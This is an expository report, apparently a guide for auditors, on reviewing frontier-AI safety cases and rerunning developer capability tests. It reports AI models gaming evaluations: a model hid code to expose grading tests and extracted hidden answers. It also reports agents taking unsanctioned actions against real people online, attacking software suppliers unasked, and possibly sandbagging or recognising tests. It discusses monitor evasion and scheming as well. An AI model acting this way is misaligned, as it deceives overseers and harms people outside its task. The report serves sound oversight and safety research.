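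The reviewers could not establish which decision the safety case supported. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that the case played some part in the release. But DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been a research exercise. The reviewers still judged it by the standards for a deployment decision.

That choice makes some of their criticisms look harsher than others. For instance, they complained that DeepMind had not published a hazard log or a target for acceptable risk, which few people would expect from a research paper. But their doubts about whether the tests support the claim apply whatever the paper was for. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

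An auditor working directly with a developer could settle most of these points in the first week. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. Larkmoor's auditor could ask for a one-page statement of the decision, the model version, the users and the harm in question.

The page should also say when the case expires. DeepMind expected its conclusion to cover immediate successors to the model within four months. But developers keep trying to improve models' planning and their ability to work out what other people believe, because customers find both useful. Both would also help a model to scheme, so the developer should also name the test results or changes to the model that would end the case before its expiry date.

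### The system and the routes to harm

Next, the reviewer needs a description of the whole system. DeepMind did not provide one, so the reviewers wrote their own, which listed eleven components. These included the language model, its memory and tools, the software that assembles its instructions, the monitors that watch it, and the people who set tasks and approve actions. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model itself.

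The other components of the system can supply what the model lacks. A model that cannot work out where it is running might find out from its instructions. A model also needs less stealth to carry out a harmful plan if the surrounding software splits up the work.

Using this description, the reviewers listed possible routes to severe harm and compared them with DeepMind's. In one of their scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent broad access to systems close to live services. The agent writes the requested code but also changes some settings for routing traffic. A colleague approves the change without noticing the danger, and under ordinary load the new settings cause a chain of failures that cuts off cloud customers such as hospitals and payment companies. The agent does not need to hide anything or know anything about its situation, so the claim in DeepMind's diagram covers this scenario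 but DeepMind's argument about scheming does not.

Reviewers should list the ways the model could cause harm before they read the developer's list, because it is hard to think of what a list leaves out after reading it. Larkmoor's auditor might ask what would happen if a customer connected the model to a ready-made hacking toolkit. Larkmoor says its model cannot break into a network "without expert help". Experts wrote the toolkit, so the company would have to decide whether using it counts as expert help.

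### Testing each step and recording defeaters

DeepMind's argument had two main premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so the reviewers looked for ways the premises might be false. They argued that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still do harm if someone gave it the relevant information, and that a model with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability alone could be enough to cause harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both, and the reviewers recommended that DeepMind rewrite the argument to say so.

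The first premise also depends on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill to cause it. The reviewers looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

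CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents show that a single change can do enormous damage once an organisation has accepted it, and that the person who makes the change does not need to be exceptionally stealthy. Because both were accidents, they do not show what a person trying to cause harm could get past a suspicious colleague.

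Reading the works a developer cites takes little effort and can expose a weak step in its argument. DeepMind cited two works as showing expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The reviewers found that these works support only the weaker claim that deliberate scheming requires some unspecified degree of awareness. One of the two also describes ways a model can go wrong without any situational awareness, such as by learning the wrong goal in training.

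The review lists 20 defeaters, each labelled with the step it challenges. To its credit, DeepMind had already raised half of them. It said they were important but that it expected the case to hold in the near future. However, it did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. An auditor should refuse to sign off until somebody has answered or accepted each item on such a list, as the Nimrod's reviewers should have done with their open hazards.

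### Weighing the evidence

A test result can be consistent with a claim and still say little about it. Assurance 2.0 therefore has the reviewer compare two probabilities: how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Their ratio is known as the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

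A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly matters.

Larkmoor's model failed all sixty runs. A model that cannot break into a network would always do this, so the first probability is 1. If the alternative is a model that succeeds on average once in every twenty attempts, it would fail all sixty about 4.6 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of about 22. An auditor who began with even odds would end up about 96 per cent confident in Larkmoor's claim.

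Suppose the auditor thinks there is an even chance that the time limit was too short for any model to finish. The probability that a capable model would fail all sixty runs is then about 0.52 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.046). The ratio falls to 1.9, and the auditor's confidence to about 66 per cent, even though Larkmoor's results are the same. Another sixty runs under the same time limit would barely help. The auditor would learn much more by finding out whether the limit was too short.

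Barrett and colleagues graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than publish numbers like these. They thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too closely related to one another, and their main disagreement with DeepMind was about what the tests measured. The two people who did the grading said that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful.

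DeepMind used five tests of stealth. The reviewers gave most weight to two of them. One required the model to hide evidence of an improper act, and the other required it to get forbidden content past a monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, as one would expect if it lacked stealth. A third test required the model to break rules covertly over many steps, so a model could fail it just by planning badly. The reviewers thought the other two were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35 to 56 per cent of the time, though this may measure persuasion more than stealth.

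Nine of the eleven tests in the situational awareness suite gave the model much the same puzzle, in which it had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. Most of the tests also ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that a model builds up over time from its memory and instructions.

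For both stealth and situational awareness, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the ability in these tests, because it should have done better if the claim were false. They found only weak support for the claim that mattered for deployment, that the model lacked the ability when the company used it. A model that had the ability in actual use, with memory, tools and helpful instructions, might well have failed the same tests.

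### Building a counter-case

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against important parts of the safety case. A counter-case has to show that the developer has not justified its conclusion, but it does not have to prove that the system will cause harm. Defeaters can look like small complaints when they are listed, and a counter-case shows how several of them combine.

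The first objection was to DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests. The model might have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and DeepMind had acknowledged this without ruling it out. The reviewers added that safety engineers often need to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that no known method can show this through external testing alone. After *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Larkmoor's sixty runs without a failure would establish a limit of about one in twenty, while a limit of one in a billion would take about three billion runs.

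No inability claim that rests on tests of this kind could meet that standard, so the objection applies more to the method than to DeepMind's use of it. Nobody has agreed that frontier AI must meet a figure of one in a billion. The reviewers' points about narrow and overlapping tests do not depend on that figure and are more persuasive.

The second counter-case concerned human oversight. DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or how much they would have to read. A model can produce more than people can check, and reviewers tire and come to trust the model. If AI also writes the monitoring software, the oversight may depend on the system it is meant to control.

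In the third, the reviewers argued that testing the product is not enough without evidence about the organisation. A developer also needs to control changes between versions, have someone independent verify the testing software, and give somebody the authority to stop a release.

Clymer and colleagues had earlier suggested reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A counter-case is more modest, and Larkmoor's auditor could write one in a couple of pages, using the crashed runs, the short time limit and the runs in which the model almost succeeded. Larkmoor would then have to answer the argument as a whole.

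### METR's reviews with private material

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports, which are similar to safety cases. Unlike DeepMind's reviewers, METR saw nonpublic material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding backdoors in code. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers whether a model could automate dangerous research.

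| Report reviewed | Private material | METR's conclusion | What METR could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Agreed that the risk was very low | Estimates of how much more computing power went into newer models; most of Anthropic's written answers |
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised tests; the upper limit of its abilities |
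| Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Survey questions, internal monitoring results, internal review | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it | The full follow-up conversations with survey respondents; whether AI research gives early warning for other fields |

In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic used as evidence that the model was not hiding bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out, and its reasoning would then look as clean as that of a model without bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure from training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts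 of its report. The subject came up again in Anthropic's August 2026 report, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) described the grading pressure on the models' reasoning as "quite a lot".

In March 2026, METR mainly disputed Anthropic's tests of how Opus 4.6 behaves. It thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*, and that Anthropic had not studied how this affected the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, such as cheating on METR's own tasks, and suspected there might be more. It said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

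Private material eased some of METR's doubts and added to others. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at doing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the true result was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report might contain undetected mistakes.

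The other dispute concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, the company's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them at first gave answers suggesting that it might. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. The survey also offered no answer more sceptical than "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so the risk could be considerable even if all 16 had sincerely chosen that answer.

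In its updated review, METR moved its complaint about the inaccurate summary from the main list of issues to an appendix, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version, which describes the report as METR received it. This is good advice, because a reader who skipped the appendix to the updated review could easily miss that Anthropic had misdescribed its main piece of evidence.

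METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times, but in 2026 it did so partly because of evidence that an auditor would not have before a release. In March it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report, but by then it also had its own tests and months of public use to draw on. An auditor reading the same report before the model's release would have had to ask for much more evidence or withhold agreement.

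### Confirmation bias and hostile review

Some safety engineers object to writing an argument that a system is safe, because people who set out to reach that conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it, interpret doubtful evidence generously, and stop looking once they have enough. The engineer Nancy Leveson is closely associated with this criticism. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has made a related complaint about AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development.

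Anthropic's survey shows how such bias could enter the evidence and favour a reassuring result, even if everyone acted honestly. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. Follow-up messages went only to employees whose answers implied more risk.

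Barrett and colleagues answer the objection with Leveson's own advice that reviewers should try to show that the system is not safe, to counter the bias of the people who wrote the case. They also propose naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, so that staff find it easier to accept harsh criticism.

Some evidence suggests that outside criticism improves these documents. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report. But a developer can resolve some objections just by wording a claim more carefully, which makes the document more accurate without making the model safer.

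Hostile review works better against bias in the argument, where the reviewer can see each step, than against bias in what the developer chose to measure. METR could criticise the survey's wording because Anthropic shared the questions, whereas a reader of the public report would have seen only the summary. Hostile reviewers can also be biased, since a determined critic can find an objection to almost any argument. They should test their objections as strictly as the developer's evidence, and say which ones would change the decision.

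### Which of the three questions this answers

Reviewing documents mainly answers the second question, whether the evidence supports the claim. The reviewers of DeepMind's case didn't need to run its eleven situational awareness tests to show that nine were nearly the same, and their criticism would be valid even if every test result was accurate.

A reviewer can use private material to partly answer the first question, whether the evidence is what the developer says it is, as METR did with the survey. But in 2025 METR could compare Anthropic's written answers with only one employee's account. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring because it had asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. Still, one interview can test only the answers that the employee knows something about.

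Document review reveals very little about the third question, whether the claim is true of the system as deployed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons had not run on a large number of conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. METR did not review the sections on biological weapons in Anthropic's February report, so it did not overlook the problem. But a reviewer could have read a sound description of the filters and found no fault in the argument. Somebody would have had to send a test request through the contractors' service, or check its logs for filter activity, to discover that the filters were off.

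## Repeating and extending the developer's tests

An auditor who has checked Larkmoor's argument still doesn't know whether the model would fail if somebody else set the tasks. To find out, the auditor should rerun a sample of Larkmoor's tests, read the transcripts and check the scoring, try to bring out more of the model's ability, and set private tests that Larkmoor has never seen, in this order. The first two steps are fairly cheap and can show that Larkmoor's reported result is wrong. The last two cost more, but they can show that the claim is false even if the result is accurate.

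### Rerunning a sample

The auditor does not have to repeat all sixty runs. Assessors more commonly rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum. At Larkmoor, the auditor would start with the runs in which the model was one step from taking over the practice network, then add a few at random so that Larkmoor could not predict the selection. The auditor would need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which developers often struggle to supply in full. Reruns often reveal small mistakes, such as a bug in the test software or a prompt that gives a different result when reworded slightly.

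A single break-in would refute Larkmoor's claim, but ten more failures would add little support for it, because a model that succeeds one time in four would still fail all ten attempts about 6 per cent of the time. A rerun with no break-ins mainly confirms that Larkmoor's apparatus works as described.

The auditor should also check that somebody can solve the tasks. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025, on five simulated network attacks, with 30 trials for each test. Neither gpt-oss nor any other model in the comparison ever succeeded, even with hints, so the results could not show whether gpt-oss was weaker at these attacks than OpenAI's best models of the time. Larkmoor's auditor could give the sixty tasks to a skilled human or a stronger model, using the same software. If that person or model also failed, the tasks might be broken, or too hard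 to distinguish a harmless model from a fairly dangerous one.

### What sixty failures can support

The 3/*n* limit for *n* runs without a success is a rule of thumb. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each will fail all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The exact 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

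upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For Larkmoor's sixty runs, the bound is about 4.9 per cent. Any rate below that is plausible, including one that would worry a customer. A model that succeeded in 4.9 per cent of attempts would have about a 45 per cent chance of getting in at least once in twelve attempts, and an attacker can usually try again.

To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, Larkmoor would need about 30,000 runs without a success. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a recent British government test, the faster of two successful models took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. At those rates, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take 53 years if done one at a time. A large developer could afford this and do many runs at once, but it would also need many different tasks.

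The number of tasks matters because the formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the auditor finds that Larkmoor's sixty tasks are ten small variations on each of six intrusions, and that a model that can do one variation of an intrusion can do all ten. Larkmoor then has only six independent results, and the bound rises to about 39 per cent. Another hundred variations on the same six intrusions would not lower the bound.

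The tasks also have to represent what customers will do. For example, Larkmoor might have tested only networks with up-to-date software. If a fifth of real targets run older software, and the model can break into half of those, its overall success rate is at least 10 per cent, twice the 5 per cent bound, even though all sixty failures are genuine.

Finally, the bound applies only to the model with the tools, instructions and time it had in the tests, and more runs under the same conditions don't make up for poor elicitation. The same formula bounds the failure rate when a model always succeeds, but elicitation is less of a concern in that case, because a successful break-in already shows that the model is capable of one.

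### Transcripts and scoring

The auditor can use the transcripts to separate real attempts that failed from crashes, refusals and runs that hit the time limit. Only the real attempts are good evidence that the model can't do the task.

The auditor also has to look for cheating. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in every cyber capability evaluation it ran. In June, cheating had prevented METR from getting a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

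METR tried to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

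METR (2026) obtained very different results depending on how it scored these attempts. Under its usual rule, which treats cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours but left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It had put the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

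METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but it made the outside evaluator's conclusion depend partly on the developer's own results. METR also noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

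How to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can write good software, a stolen answer is a failure. But Larkmoor claims that its model cannot break into networks, and a model that breaks into the test software to find the answer has shown some of the relevant skill. If Larkmoor marked those runs as failures, it would be using evidence of hacking ability to argue that the model lacks it. The auditor should write the scoring rule before seeing the results, and report how the conclusion changes under other reasonable rules.

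Reading a handful of transcripts is not enough. In August, AISI disclosed that it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and that in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. An auditor who read ten of the transcripts at random would have had about a 41 per cent chance of missing every run in which this happened. Auditors can instead use software, such as the tools AISI has published, to search every transcript, and then read the suspicious ones closely.

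### Bringing out more of the model's ability

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a developer's tests brought out of a model and what a determined user could get from it. The auditor could look for one at Larkmoor by giving the model more time, better tools, several attempts or further training on similar tasks. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both its measurements of agents' abilities and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. If a few such improvements let Larkmoor's model break in, the claim would be false even if all sixty original results were correct.

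If the improvements do not help, the auditor has better reason to believe Larkmoor, but not proof. OpenAI says its cyber results for gpt-oss are probably lower bounds, because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. Larkmoor's inability claim requires an upper bound. Even without deliberate underperformance, which needs separate tests, an auditor can only reduce the chance that someone else will find a much better method.

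Elicitation was especially important for gpt-oss because anyone could download the weights and train the model to do things OpenAI had taught it to refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do this first. The company trained one version, with web browsing, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking challenges. It also rewarded versions for complying with unsafe requests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field.

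OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments. OpenAI thought few outsiders had the infrastructure and expertise to run such large experiments. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from an earlier experiment on another model, and met the paper's authors for an hour. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

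The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations and understood OpenAI to have adopted nine of them, but METR (2025) counted eight as fully implemented. The table covers METR's six urgent recommendations and the three urgent ones that OpenAI rejected. Several concern ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3, an earlier model close to the "High" level, had not beaten the experts.

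| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Adopted. An earlier version had overestimated performance; OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Adopted. OpenAI added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors |
| Show how results improve with more computing effort at test time | Adopted. OpenAI says it added plots for biology and cyber; METR noted them for one evaluation |
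| State what money, skill and data a low-resource attacker would have | Adopted in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Adopted. OpenAI reported results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Publish clear criteria for the "High" level | Partly addressed. OpenAI described a "holistic process" and later mentioned internal thresholds, but did not share them |
| Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, in all evaluations | Rejected. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain |
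| Remove ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds | Rejected. OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap |
| Estimate how much an open model could help where closed models refuse | Rejected. Closed models already seldom refused the harmless substitute tasks, so OpenAI expected to learn little |

The review improved OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also added a troubleshooting test based on procedures that are not available online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. However, the reviewers could not have found a mistake that only appears when somebody reruns the experiment. Without the thresholds, they also could not check whether the scores justified the decision that gpt-oss was below "High". An auditor at Larkmoor should ask for the "High" threshold in writing before seeing any results.

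### Private tests

Private tests make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the questions, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI, for example, left college-level hacking challenges out of its results for a version of gpt-oss specially trained for cybersecurity, because the challenges had been in that version's training data. Larkmoor's auditor could build a new practice network or hire a specialist who already has one.

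The UK government has built a series of such networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company, in 2 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an evaluator with time for only five attempts would see no successes about a third of the time.

AISI's hardest network so far, *Zero Energy*, imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of the two models without their cyber safeguards. The models had no login credentials or internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*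 reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Its failures are better evidence than the zeros in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests because other models' successes show that the network can be broken into.

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs put the 95 per cent lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at about 78 per cent under those conditions. The conditions were also easier than AISI had intended, because a mistake in the network's router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Automated protection was running on the computers, but no security team was watching or responding. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre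 cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

Private tests can also disagree. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another outside evaluator, found in September that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. On December 1, AISI reported that the model had succeeded against a hardened network. The targets were different, so both evaluators may be right. But a customer who had read only the September assessment could easily have expected the model to fail on Zero Energy.

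### Government testing before release

AISI has usually tested models before their public release, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in September. It ran simulations to see whether the model would attack suppliers of software that others rely on, even though nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its task. The Next Web reported that the pre-release model, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

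OpenAI's own simulation, by contrast, recorded 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The new model may well have behaved better on most tasks but worse in the situation AISI chose. An auditor who only repeated OpenAI's simulation would have confirmed the improvement without finding the attacks.

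A government can bring expertise and classified knowledge that a private auditor lacks, but it may not have a right to test models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies had launched those models two days before Politico's report. AISI had also paused its own highest-risk cyber tests after the incident in which agents acted against real people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says it could resume most work around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. A buyer therefore can't assume that a government has tested a given model, and should ask which version it tested and when.

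Private evaluators also have too little time. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before release and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, they often need at least 20 business days. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so an evaluator with four business days could run many copies at once but would have little time to read the transcripts, fix mistakes and try again.

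### How far the results apply

Independent testing is arguably the strongest check available on a claim about what a model can do. Test results can directly contradict the developer's claim, which a review of documents seldom can. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. When several evaluators reach the same conclusion by different methods, a mistake in one test is less likely to explain it.

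Yet evaluators often warn that their results may not hold under other conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make sure results applied much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to a larger system, or to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. In November, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

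Both views are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to when the claim is that a model cannot do something. One genuine success refutes that claim, even if the model would succeed less often in the real world. Failures support it only if the model would also fail with every network, tool and method that customers might try, so doubts about generalisation matter much more when the test result favours the developer. For claims about how a model tends to behave, neither good nor bad results transfer easily to the real world, as the conflicting simulations of GPT-6 Astra suggest.

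Larkmoor's auditor can reduce the problem by testing the assembled service on several quite different networks, with different tools and time limits. If the results change sharply between settings, the auditor has little reason to expect them to stay the same for customers. If the model fails in every setting, the auditor could support a narrower claim that names those networks, tools and limits, but should not endorse Larkmoor's unqualified "cannot".

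## Testing for behaviour that a model hides

The tests described so far assume that the model tries to do the task. If Larkmoor's model recognises a practice network and holds back, the sixty failures are recorded accurately, but the model could have succeeded. Giving it new tasks and more time may not help, because it could hold back again.

Such sandbagging differs from an open refusal, which the auditor can see in the transcript, and from poor elicitation, which better tools can fix. Tests of how a model tends to behave have a similar weakness. A model may follow the rules because it detects a test, or break them because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

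### Why the developer may not know

An auditor can search the records and interview staff to find out whether employees are hiding a bad result, but neither helps if everyone at Larkmoor believes the sixty results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a developer could cause sandbagging by accident. It might try to remove a dangerous ability with a method that only suppresses it. Or it might train a model to stop refusing requests, and the model might do the work badly instead.

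The second possibility is awkward for Larkmoor's auditor, who would normally ask for a version of the model without refusals. If the training that removed the refusals also made the model underperform, the transcripts would show sixty apparently sincere attempts, and Larkmoor could honestly attest that, as far as anyone there knew, the model had done its best.

A model can also start to reason about tests without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 in which this reasoning emerged from training meant only to improve the model's abilities.

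### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in 12 models. They showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked, for example, whether the exchange was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. Their main score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored highest in their family, so models released since then may recognise tests even better.

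Earlier measurements counted how often a model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. In 2025, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of its scheming test runs, according to Li and colleagues. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Apollo and OpenAI found the same upward trend during reinforcement learning that year, as Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. These counts are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without writing that it has.

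Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise tests, and assumed that the models answered honestly. But they cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Evaluation awareness is therefore directly relevant to Apollo's current assessment at OpenAI, where one claim is that strong tests do not bring out subversive behaviour.

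Larkmoor's auditor could mix the sixty transcripts with records of real work and ask the model which is which. The real records should come from Larkmoor's own model, because Li and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the variation in their scores for real-use transcripts depended on which model had written the transcript. If the model easily picks out the practice network, the auditor should make the network more realistic and give the original failures less weight. The auditor would still not know whether the model had held back.

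### Three ways to look

In a behavioural search, the auditor tries many kinds of conversation to provoke the hidden behaviour or an admission of it. Besides asking questions, the auditor can write the first few words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue instead of a conversation. A model that hides the behaviour when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in another role. These techniques need only black-box access, though the auditor may need more control over the input format than customers get.

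With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on examples of this activity, such as when they tell the model to be honest and when they tell it to lie. The auditor can run the probe during the intrusion tasks to see whether the activity looks more like lying than honesty. A *sparse autoencoder* separates the activity into many recurring patterns, which the auditor interprets by reading the passages that activate each one. The auditor can also amplify a pattern, such as one associated with honesty, and see how the model's answers change.

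The third method is to train the model further, which can reveal sandbagging as well as poor elicitation. This training may require only one or a few worked solutions to a task.

### Blind experiments with people

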